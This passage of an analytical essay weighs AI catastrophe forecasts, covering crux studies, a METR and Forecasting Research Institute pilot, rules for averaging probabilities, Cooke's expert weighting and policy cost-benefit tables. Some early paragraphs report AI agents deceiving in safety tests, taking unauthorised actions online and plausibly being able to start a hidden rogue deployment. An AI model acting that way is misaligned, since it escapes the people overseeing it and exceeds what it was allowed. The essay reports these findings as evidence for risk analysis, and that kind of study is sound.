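Whether METR would find the capabilities was the best shared crux in the 2023 collaboration, but the answer would close only about 5% of the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant. The researchers illustrate this with a sceptic they call Blake, who put the risk at 0.2%, and a concerned participant they call Yael, who put it at 22.9%. If METR found the capabilities, Blake's estimate would rise to 0.22% and Yael's to 30.5%, widening the gap from 23 points to 30. If it didn't, Yael's estimate would fall to 19.4% and the gap would shrink to 19 points.

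The researchers combined Blake's 15% chance of such a finding with Yael's 31.5% to get about 22%, which is why they expected the two to move closer. With Yael's probability alone, the expected gap doesn't change. If people who update consistently expected their estimate to rise or fall on average, they would already have changed it. The crux should therefore lead to agreement mainly if the dangerous capabilities fail to appear.

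For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR assessed the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises the conclusion that these agents "plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal" rogue deployment, meaning a set of agents running on their own without people knowing. Starting such a deployment is easier than keeping it running once people try to stop it, so this finding alone doesn't meet the crux's conditions. But it comes much closer than one would expect from the median sceptic's 1% estimate.

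Other evidence from 2026 also concerns real behaviour, which interested the sceptics. *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that agents in a British safety evaluation took unauthorised actions online. In September, METR's president testified to the US Senate about an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and about similar risks across the industry (*Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, 2026). One of the sceptics' most valuable questions was whether an expensive system would seek power, for example by hacking, and its developers would then try to disable or destroy it. Unauthorised actions alone meet at most the first of these two conditions.

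It would help to ask the 2023 sceptics, or people with similar views, whether these events have changed their estimates, because people don't reliably predict what will change their minds. When concerned participants spent about ten minutes imagining two AI disasters with a rising death toll by 2030, their median estimate of the risk if those disasters happened was 37%. When they spent about an hour on the question, it was 17%, which is lower than their estimate without any disaster.

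### How forecasters would read faster AI research

In 2025 METR and the Forecasting Research Institute ran a pilot survey on a narrower question, whether using AI to automate AI research would triple the pace of AI progress. They asked eight people with experience in AI research or AI forecasting, and ten superforecasters, whether some two-year period before 2029 would see as much progress as the six years from 2018 to 2024. They measured progress by effective compute, which counts both the extra computing power developers use and the computing power that better methods save.

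The experts gave such an acceleration a 20% chance and the superforecasters gave it 8%. Participants then forecast again, supposing that by 2027 AI did better than human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. The experts' median became 20.5% and the superforecasters' became 18%, so most of the gap closed, almost entirely because the superforecasters raised their forecasts. Learning that AI beat people on research tasks that take a day would not have changed either group's forecast much, because many participants already expected it.

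The groups remained far apart on what an acceleration would do to society. The survey covered four extreme events, including world energy use doubling or halving within a year and a disaster on the scale of COVID-19. The experts' medians were above 18% for every event, and the superforecasters' were below 0.5%. Both groups raised their estimates by similar factors when they assumed a threefold or even a tenfold acceleration, so the experts' estimates remained many times higher.

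The experts generally assumed that a threefold acceleration meant AGI had arrived. The superforecasters were divided on that, and they expected physical limits and human intervention to prevent the extreme outcomes. Only one of the eight experts had a doctorate in computer science, and some participants' answers differed by several orders of magnitude, so the exact medians mean little. Still, the pattern matches the superforecasters' answers about Carlsmith's premises.

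The evidence that persuaded the superforecasters may also be hard to obtain. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities AI needs for AI R&D are also getting harder to measure. METR separately estimated that Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before, but this is below the pilot's threefold mark and is based on test scores instead of effective compute. A clear result on month-long projects would help settle how fast AI will improve, but none of the pilot's scenarios led the two groups to agree on what society would do next.

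## Combining both sides into one estimate

Someone who has to set a budget may need a single number even if the two sides can't agree on what would settle their dispute. In the XPT, the median AI expert gave a 12% chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 2.13%. The plain average is about 7.1%. The main alternative is to average the odds geometrically, by multiplying them and taking the square root. A probability of 12% means odds of 0.12/0.88, or 0.136, and 2.13% means odds of 0.0218:

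√(0.136 × 0.0218) ≈ 0.0545

Odds of 0.0545 are a probability of about 5.2%.

### Averaging probabilities or averaging odds

Averaging probabilities is correct when exactly one source is right and you have no idea which. Suppose a bag of sweets is equally likely to come from either of two factories. One factory makes 12% of its sweets red and the other 2.13%, so the chance that the next sweet is red is the average, 7.1%. The dispute over AI is partly like this, because the two groups start from different assumptions about what advanced AI would be.

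Averaging odds suits people who have each weighed everything they know, including the other side's arguments. It also treats new evidence consistently. Suppose both groups see a warning sign that is twice as likely if a catastrophe is coming, so everyone doubles their odds. The two estimates become 21.4% and 4.2%. Averaging the odds gives 9.8% whether you combine the estimates before or after the warning. Averaging the probabilities gives 13.2% if you combine them before and 12.8% if you combine them after. This gap isn't necessarily a fault, because the warning surprised the AI experts slightly less, which earns them a little more weight, and giving them that weight removes the gap.

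On about 850 settled Metaculus questions, with recent forecasts weighted more heavily, averaging odds had a Brier score of 0.116, compared with 0.122 for averaging probabilities (lower is better). Without that weighting, averaging odds scored 0.130, so the weighting mattered more than the choice between odds and probabilities. Averaging odds also gives more extreme estimates than averaging probabilities, which improves accuracy if forecasters are too cautious but reduces it otherwise.

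Averaging the probabilities and taking the geometric mean of the odds differ most when one estimate is tiny. For extinction by 2030, the AI experts said 0.02% and the superforecasters 0.0001%. Averaging the probabilities gives 0.01%, and the geometric mean of the odds gives about a seventh of that. If one group said zero, the geometric mean would be zero whatever the other group said. *Average probabilities, not log odds* considers two experts who say 1% and 10%, when the reader doesn't know which to trust. The plain average is 5.5%, while the geometric mean of the odds gives 3.2%. The plain average seems safer for a reader who can't rule out that the more worried expert is right.

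Both rules always give an answer between the two estimates, which can be wrong if each side has evidence the other lacks. In *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities*, Kahn (2012) describes two slightly overconfident experts who assign probabilities of 70% and 80% to an event that seemed 50% likely beforehand. If their forecasts are almost perfectly correlated, the combined estimate should be 76%. If they are independent, it should be 88%, because each forecast adds evidence to the other.

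For AI, this reasoning gives very different answers depending on where the groups started. If both began at 1% and raised their estimates on separate evidence, the combined estimate should be 23%, higher than either group's own. If both began at 10%, it should be 2.6%. Nobody knows of a shared starting point, and the groups spent months exchanging evidence, so a figure between the two groups' estimates is easier to defend.

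The table shows how the answer moves if a reader trusts one group more.

| Weight on AI experts | Averaging probabilities | Averaging odds |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 11.0% | 10.2% |
| 75% | 9.5% | 7.9% |
| 50% | 7.1% | 5.2% |
| 25% | 4.6% | 3.3% |
| 10% | 3.1% | 2.5% |

Moving the weight from 25% to 75% roughly doubles the estimate under either rule, which changes it more than switching rules does. A reader therefore needs a reason for choosing particular weights.

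### Cooke's classical model

The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a method for setting weights by testing experts. Before the main questions, the experts answer "seed" questions from their field, whose answers the organiser knows or will soon know. For each one, an expert gives three values, which they judge the true answer has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. These values create four intervals, which should contain the true answer 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time.

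The calibration score measures how far the results depart from those shares. If there are N seed questions, pₖ is the expected share of answers in interval k, and sₖ is the actual share, the score is:

C = P(χ²₃ ≥ 2N Σ sₖ ln(sₖ/pₖ))

Here χ²₃ is a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom. C is roughly the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly through bad luck. A second score, I, rewards experts for giving narrow ranges. For each question it is:

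Σ pₖ ln(pₖ/rₖ)

where rₖ is the share of the whole plausible range that interval k covers, and I is the average over all the questions. An expert's weight is proportional to C × I, or zero if C falls below a cut-off. The organiser chooses the cut-off that gives the combined forecast the best score.

Suppose two experts, Anna and Ben, answer 20 seed questions. Two true values should fall outside a calibrated expert's ranges. Four fall outside Anna's, two above and two below, and eight fall outside Ben's, four above and four below. Anna's calibration score is 0.62 and Ben's is 0.006, so if their ranges are equally narrow, Anna gets about 100 times Ben's weight. Ben can't make up for this with narrower ranges, because halving their width would typically raise his information score by only about half.

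Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, tested the method on 49 studies with 530 experts. They set the weights using about 80% of each study's seed questions and scored the combined forecasts on the rest. Performance weights beat equal weights in 42 of the 49 studies. They did slightly worse on calibration, but their narrower ranges made up for it. The advantage was largest when a study had at least one very well-calibrated expert. When Cooke and colleagues shuffled answers randomly among each panel's members, the differences between experts became much smaller, so the original differences were not just luck.

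Earlier tests had scored the method on the same questions that set its weights. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) objects to this and to judging the method by the score it tries to maximise. Holding back some of the questions answers only the first objection. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites several studies in which equal weights did about as well or only slightly worse. It also cites Bolger and Rowe's calculation that detecting a difference of 0.1 between two experts' calibration would take 1,546 judgments, whereas a typical study has ten or twenty seed questions.

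The answers to seed questions also tend to share causes. If an unexpected recession changes ten economic figures at once, a well-calibrated expert can miss all ten. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, examined three social science studies and estimated that their 18 to 21 seed questions carried only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. Using 12 instead of 20 in Anna and Ben's scores would cut Anna's advantage from about 100 times to about 13 times.

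The results of the XPT's four settled questions about what AI systems can do may share causes in the same way. The AI experts were more accurate on these questions, but accuracy on the tournament's settled questions did not predict views about long-run risk. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* suggests giving more weight to forecasting specialists if one must use these estimates, because they have usually beaten domain experts. That advantage was small in the fairest comparisons, and it didn't appear in forecasts of AI.

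Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* adds that calibration describes a forecaster's whole record rather than any one estimate, and nobody has a record of forecasting AI catastrophes. Better seed questions for scoring the two groups might ask how governments and companies will respond to AI accidents, since the groups seem to disagree most about that. Until someone has scored enough answers to those questions, equal weights are a sensible default, but only because there is no good reason to prefer any others.

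### Why agreement within a group counts for less than it seems

Members of a group read the same papers and talk to one another, so they tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose each of n people makes errors with variance σ², and any two people's errors have a correlation of r. The error of their average then has a variance of σ²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. The average of m independent people would have a variance of σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent people that the group is worth:

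m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

For fifty people and a correlation of 0.5, m is 50/25.5, or about two. Adding more people barely helps, because m can never exceed 1/r. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) traces the formula to the survey statistician Leslie Kish, and Kahn derives the same expression for experts who state probabilities. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, call such upper limits "remarkably low".

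The table applies the formula to the XPT's 88 superforecasters and 32 AI experts.

| Correlation between members' errors | Superforecasters are worth | AI experts are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88 | 32 |
| 0.1 | 9.1 | 7.8 |
| 0.2 | 4.8 | 4.4 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.9 |

The superforecasters' greater numbers therefore give them almost no advantage unless their errors are nearly independent. Weighting all 120 people equally would put 73% of the weight on the superforecasters. Averaging the odds with that weight gives 3.4% instead of 5.2%, only because more superforecasters signed up.

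If one group's errors are more correlated than the other's, that group should get less weight. With a correlation of 0.5 among the superforecasters and 0.2 among the AI experts, the experts would get 69% of the weight, and the combined estimate would rise to 7.2%. But nobody can measure these correlations without knowing the outcomes. The superforecasters' estimates of extinction risk were closer together in percentage points, with three quarters of them at or below 1%, but that doesn't show how much their errors are correlated. An error that everyone shares moves all the estimates together without changing their spread.

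Discussion can make this worse. According to *When Is a Crowd Wise?* (2014), people who see one another's predictions give more similar answers, and the group's accuracy can fall. *Shared Item-Level Error* cites evidence that different language models also make correlated errors, and that the correlation is higher among more capable models. If five leading models agree on a probability, their agreement may therefore provide little more evidence than one model's estimate.

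### When a peer disagrees

A reader who has studied the arguments will also have an opinion. Philosophers disagree about how much people should revise their opinions when an epistemic peer disagrees with them. An epistemic peer is someone with the same evidence and the same ability to judge it. In David Christensen's best-known example, two friends who are equally good at arithmetic each work out everyone's share of a restaurant bill in their heads. One gets $43 and the other $45.

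On the equal-weight view, each friend should now think the two answers equally likely. Feeling sure of $43 is no reason to favour it, because the other friend feels just as sure of $45. Adam Elga, who defends this view, proposes estimating beforehand how likely you are to be the one who is right if the two of you disagree, which for a peer is 50%.

Thomas Kelly's rival theory, the total evidence view, holds that the original evidence still counts. If the bill does come to $43 each, the friend who added it up correctly has better reason to be confident than the friend who made a mistake. Both should take the disagreement seriously, but they need not reach the same conclusion. This advice is hard to apply in practice because the friend who made the mistake can't tell that it favours the other one.

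Suppose a reader works through Carlsmith's report and its critics and puts the chance of a catastrophe at 1%. On the equal-weight view, the reader could count this as a third opinion alongside the two medians, and averaging the odds of all three gives 3.0%. Even that may give the reader's estimate too much weight, since the reader is one person who took most of the arguments from the two groups. On Kelly's view, the reader may stay closer to 1%, but only if the evidence actually supports that estimate.

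The two views give similar advice when one side can show the other its mistake. In the invented case of the laboratory log, the statistician who found one escape listed seven times doesn't need to settle halfway between 5% and 1.8%, because the two will have nothing left to disagree about once the researcher sees the duplicate rows. A reader who has checked a calculation should likewise trust the check. But someone who merely finds a 5% chance that humanity loses power more plausible than a 40% chance has no comparable mistake to point to, and should move most of the way towards the middle.

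Elga accepts that people in messy moral and political disputes often don't regard each other as peers, because they disagree about so many related questions. In disputes over AI, a safety researcher may likewise think superforecasters are wrong about alignment, competition between companies and how well governments cope, and conclude that they are not peers. A superforecaster can dismiss the researcher in the same way. Each would be using their own disputed opinions as a reason to ignore the people who dispute them. It would be fairer to judge who is a peer by evidence from outside the dispute, such as whether each can restate the other's case.

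### Whether to use a number at all

Narayanan and Kapoor would not combine the estimates, at least for public policy. They argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways, and that none of them works for extinction from AI.

Inductive estimates rely on how often similar events have happened, and AI extinction has no good reference class. Hickman replies that the same is true of nuclear escalation, since nuclear weapons have been used in only one war, yet governments still have to think about how likely it is. This shows that estimates are sometimes unavoidable, but not that they are accurate.

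Deductive estimates rely on a trusted model of how the event would come about. Astronomers can estimate the risk from asteroids this way because they have seen thousands of small impacts, which they can use to work out how often large ones occur, and they can use physics to estimate roughly how large an asteroid must be for its dust to ruin harvests worldwide. For AI, people have tried to estimate when human-level systems will arrive by assuming that such systems need about as much computing power as the brain. Narayanan and Kapoor consider those assumptions far weaker than the ones about asteroids, and point out that they don't address the risk of losing control of such a system. Carlsmith's six premises do address it, but his probabilities for them are mostly judgments.

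That leaves subjective estimates, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". When they read the XPT participants' explanations, they found the kind of speculation that anyone might offer. They also suspect that the numbers are too high, because people who worry about AI are more likely to take up AI safety or forecasting. Scoring rules may raise the estimates further. Under the logarithmic score, which many forecasting sites use, a forecaster who gives an event zero probability gets an infinite penalty if it happens, so an unsure forecaster has a reason to guess high.

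This last point is weaker than it looks. A forecaster who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 0.01% or 10% gets the best expected logarithmic score by reporting the average, about 5%. That is well above the lower figure, but a cost-benefit analysis also requires the average. Narayanan and Kapoor grant that forecasters may have reasons to underestimate the risk too. They set these aside because the people calling for restrictions rely on high estimates and so must defend them. That is a reasonable rule about who must justify a restriction, but it doesn't help a reader who wants the most accurate estimate, for whom errors in either direction matter equally.

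Their political argument would apply even if the numbers were unbiased. They argue that a liberal democracy should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A government that banned companies from publishing their models' weights, for example, would owe those companies a better reason than a forecaster's hunch. But letting companies build dangerous systems also imposes a risk on people who reasonably reject the belief that the risk is negligible. The argument is stronger against bans than against spending on research or testing, because such spending limits hardly anyone's freedom.

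Hickman defends numbers mainly because words are worse. People understand "very unlikely" in very different ways, and nobody can tell from "not urgent" how much a person's view has changed. Numbers also reveal contradictions that a word like "negligible" would hide, and Hickman's own example happens to contain one. An imaginary sceptic puts the risk from AI at one in a million and gives a 1% chance of a cyberattack that uses AI to shut down the American power grid for a day. If the attack happened, the sceptic would raise the risk to one in a thousand. But 1% of one in a thousand is already one in 100,000, ten times the sceptic's overall estimate.

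Numbers can still give a false sense of shared understanding. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist about technology because she put the risk at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would use that term only for someone whose estimate was about a thousand times lower.

A single combined figure also hides how far apart the sources are. Cooke and colleagues warn about this with an example of two experts, one almost sure that a quantity lies between 0 and 1 and the other almost sure that it lies between 10 and 11. Averaging the ends of their ranges gives 5 to 6, which both consider nearly impossible. Anyone who reports 5% or 7% for an AI catastrophe should report the 2% and the 12% as well.

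Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that suit a range of risk estimates, instead of relying on one, and that would do some good even if the risk were negligible. A commenter on their essay replied that policies should also do good if the risk is high. To check either condition, someone has to state the range and work out what each policy would achieve at both ends.

### When 1% and 5% lead to different choices

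Suppose a group of governments values avoiding an AI catastrophe at $100 trillion, about a year of the world's output. They are considering three measures that would each cut the risk by a tenth. If the risk is 1%, each measure lowers it by 0.1 percentage points, which is worth $100 billion. If the risk is 5%, each measure is worth $500 billion. All the figures are invented.

| Measure | Cost | Net benefit if the risk is 1% | Net benefit if the risk is 5% | Worth doing if the risk is above |
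|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside testing of new systems | $20 billion | $80 billion | $480 billion | 0.2% |
| A one-year delay for the largest systems | $300 billion | −$200 billion | $200 billion | 3% |
| A ten-year ban | $2 trillion | −$1.9 trillion | −$1.5 trillion | 20% |

The last column is the cost divided by the value of removing a tenth of the catastrophe. Testing is worth doing at both 1% and 5%, and the ban is worth doing at neither, so the governments can decide on both policies without settling the dispute. They don't need to combine the XPT estimates either, since 2.13% and 12% are both above the 0.2% threshold for testing and below the 20% threshold for the ban.

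Only the decision about the delay depends on which group is right. The delay isn't worthwhile at the superforecasters' median estimate, but it is at the AI experts' median and at both equal-weight averages. This result depends on how much the delay would reduce the risk. If it would cut the risk by a twentieth instead of a tenth, it would be worthwhile only if the risk were above 6%. The average of the probabilities, 7.1%, would then support the delay, but the average of the odds, equivalent to 5.2%, would not. The governments would probably learn more by studying what a delay would achieve than by arguing about which average to use.

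The value they put on a catastrophe matters just as much. Some people count the loss of all future generations, which could make the $100 trillion thousands of times larger. Even the ban would then be worth doing at a tiny probability, so the difference between 1% and 5% would no longer matter. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a minute chance of eternal happiness justifies believing in God.

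The probability must also be the risk without the measure. Another commenter on their essay gave the example of an asteroid heading for Earth. If people were certain to deflect it, the chance of extinction would be close to zero, but that would be no reason to cancel the deflection. A superforecaster who gives 2.13% may already be assuming that governments will test AI systems and respond to accidents. If so, the figure understates the risk if a government does nothing.

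All of this assumes that the measures reduce the risk, but Narayanan and Kapoor expect restrictions on AI development to increase it. If they are right and a delay would raise the risk by a tenth of its initial level, the expected harm from the delay would be five times as large if that level is 5% as it would be if it is 1%.
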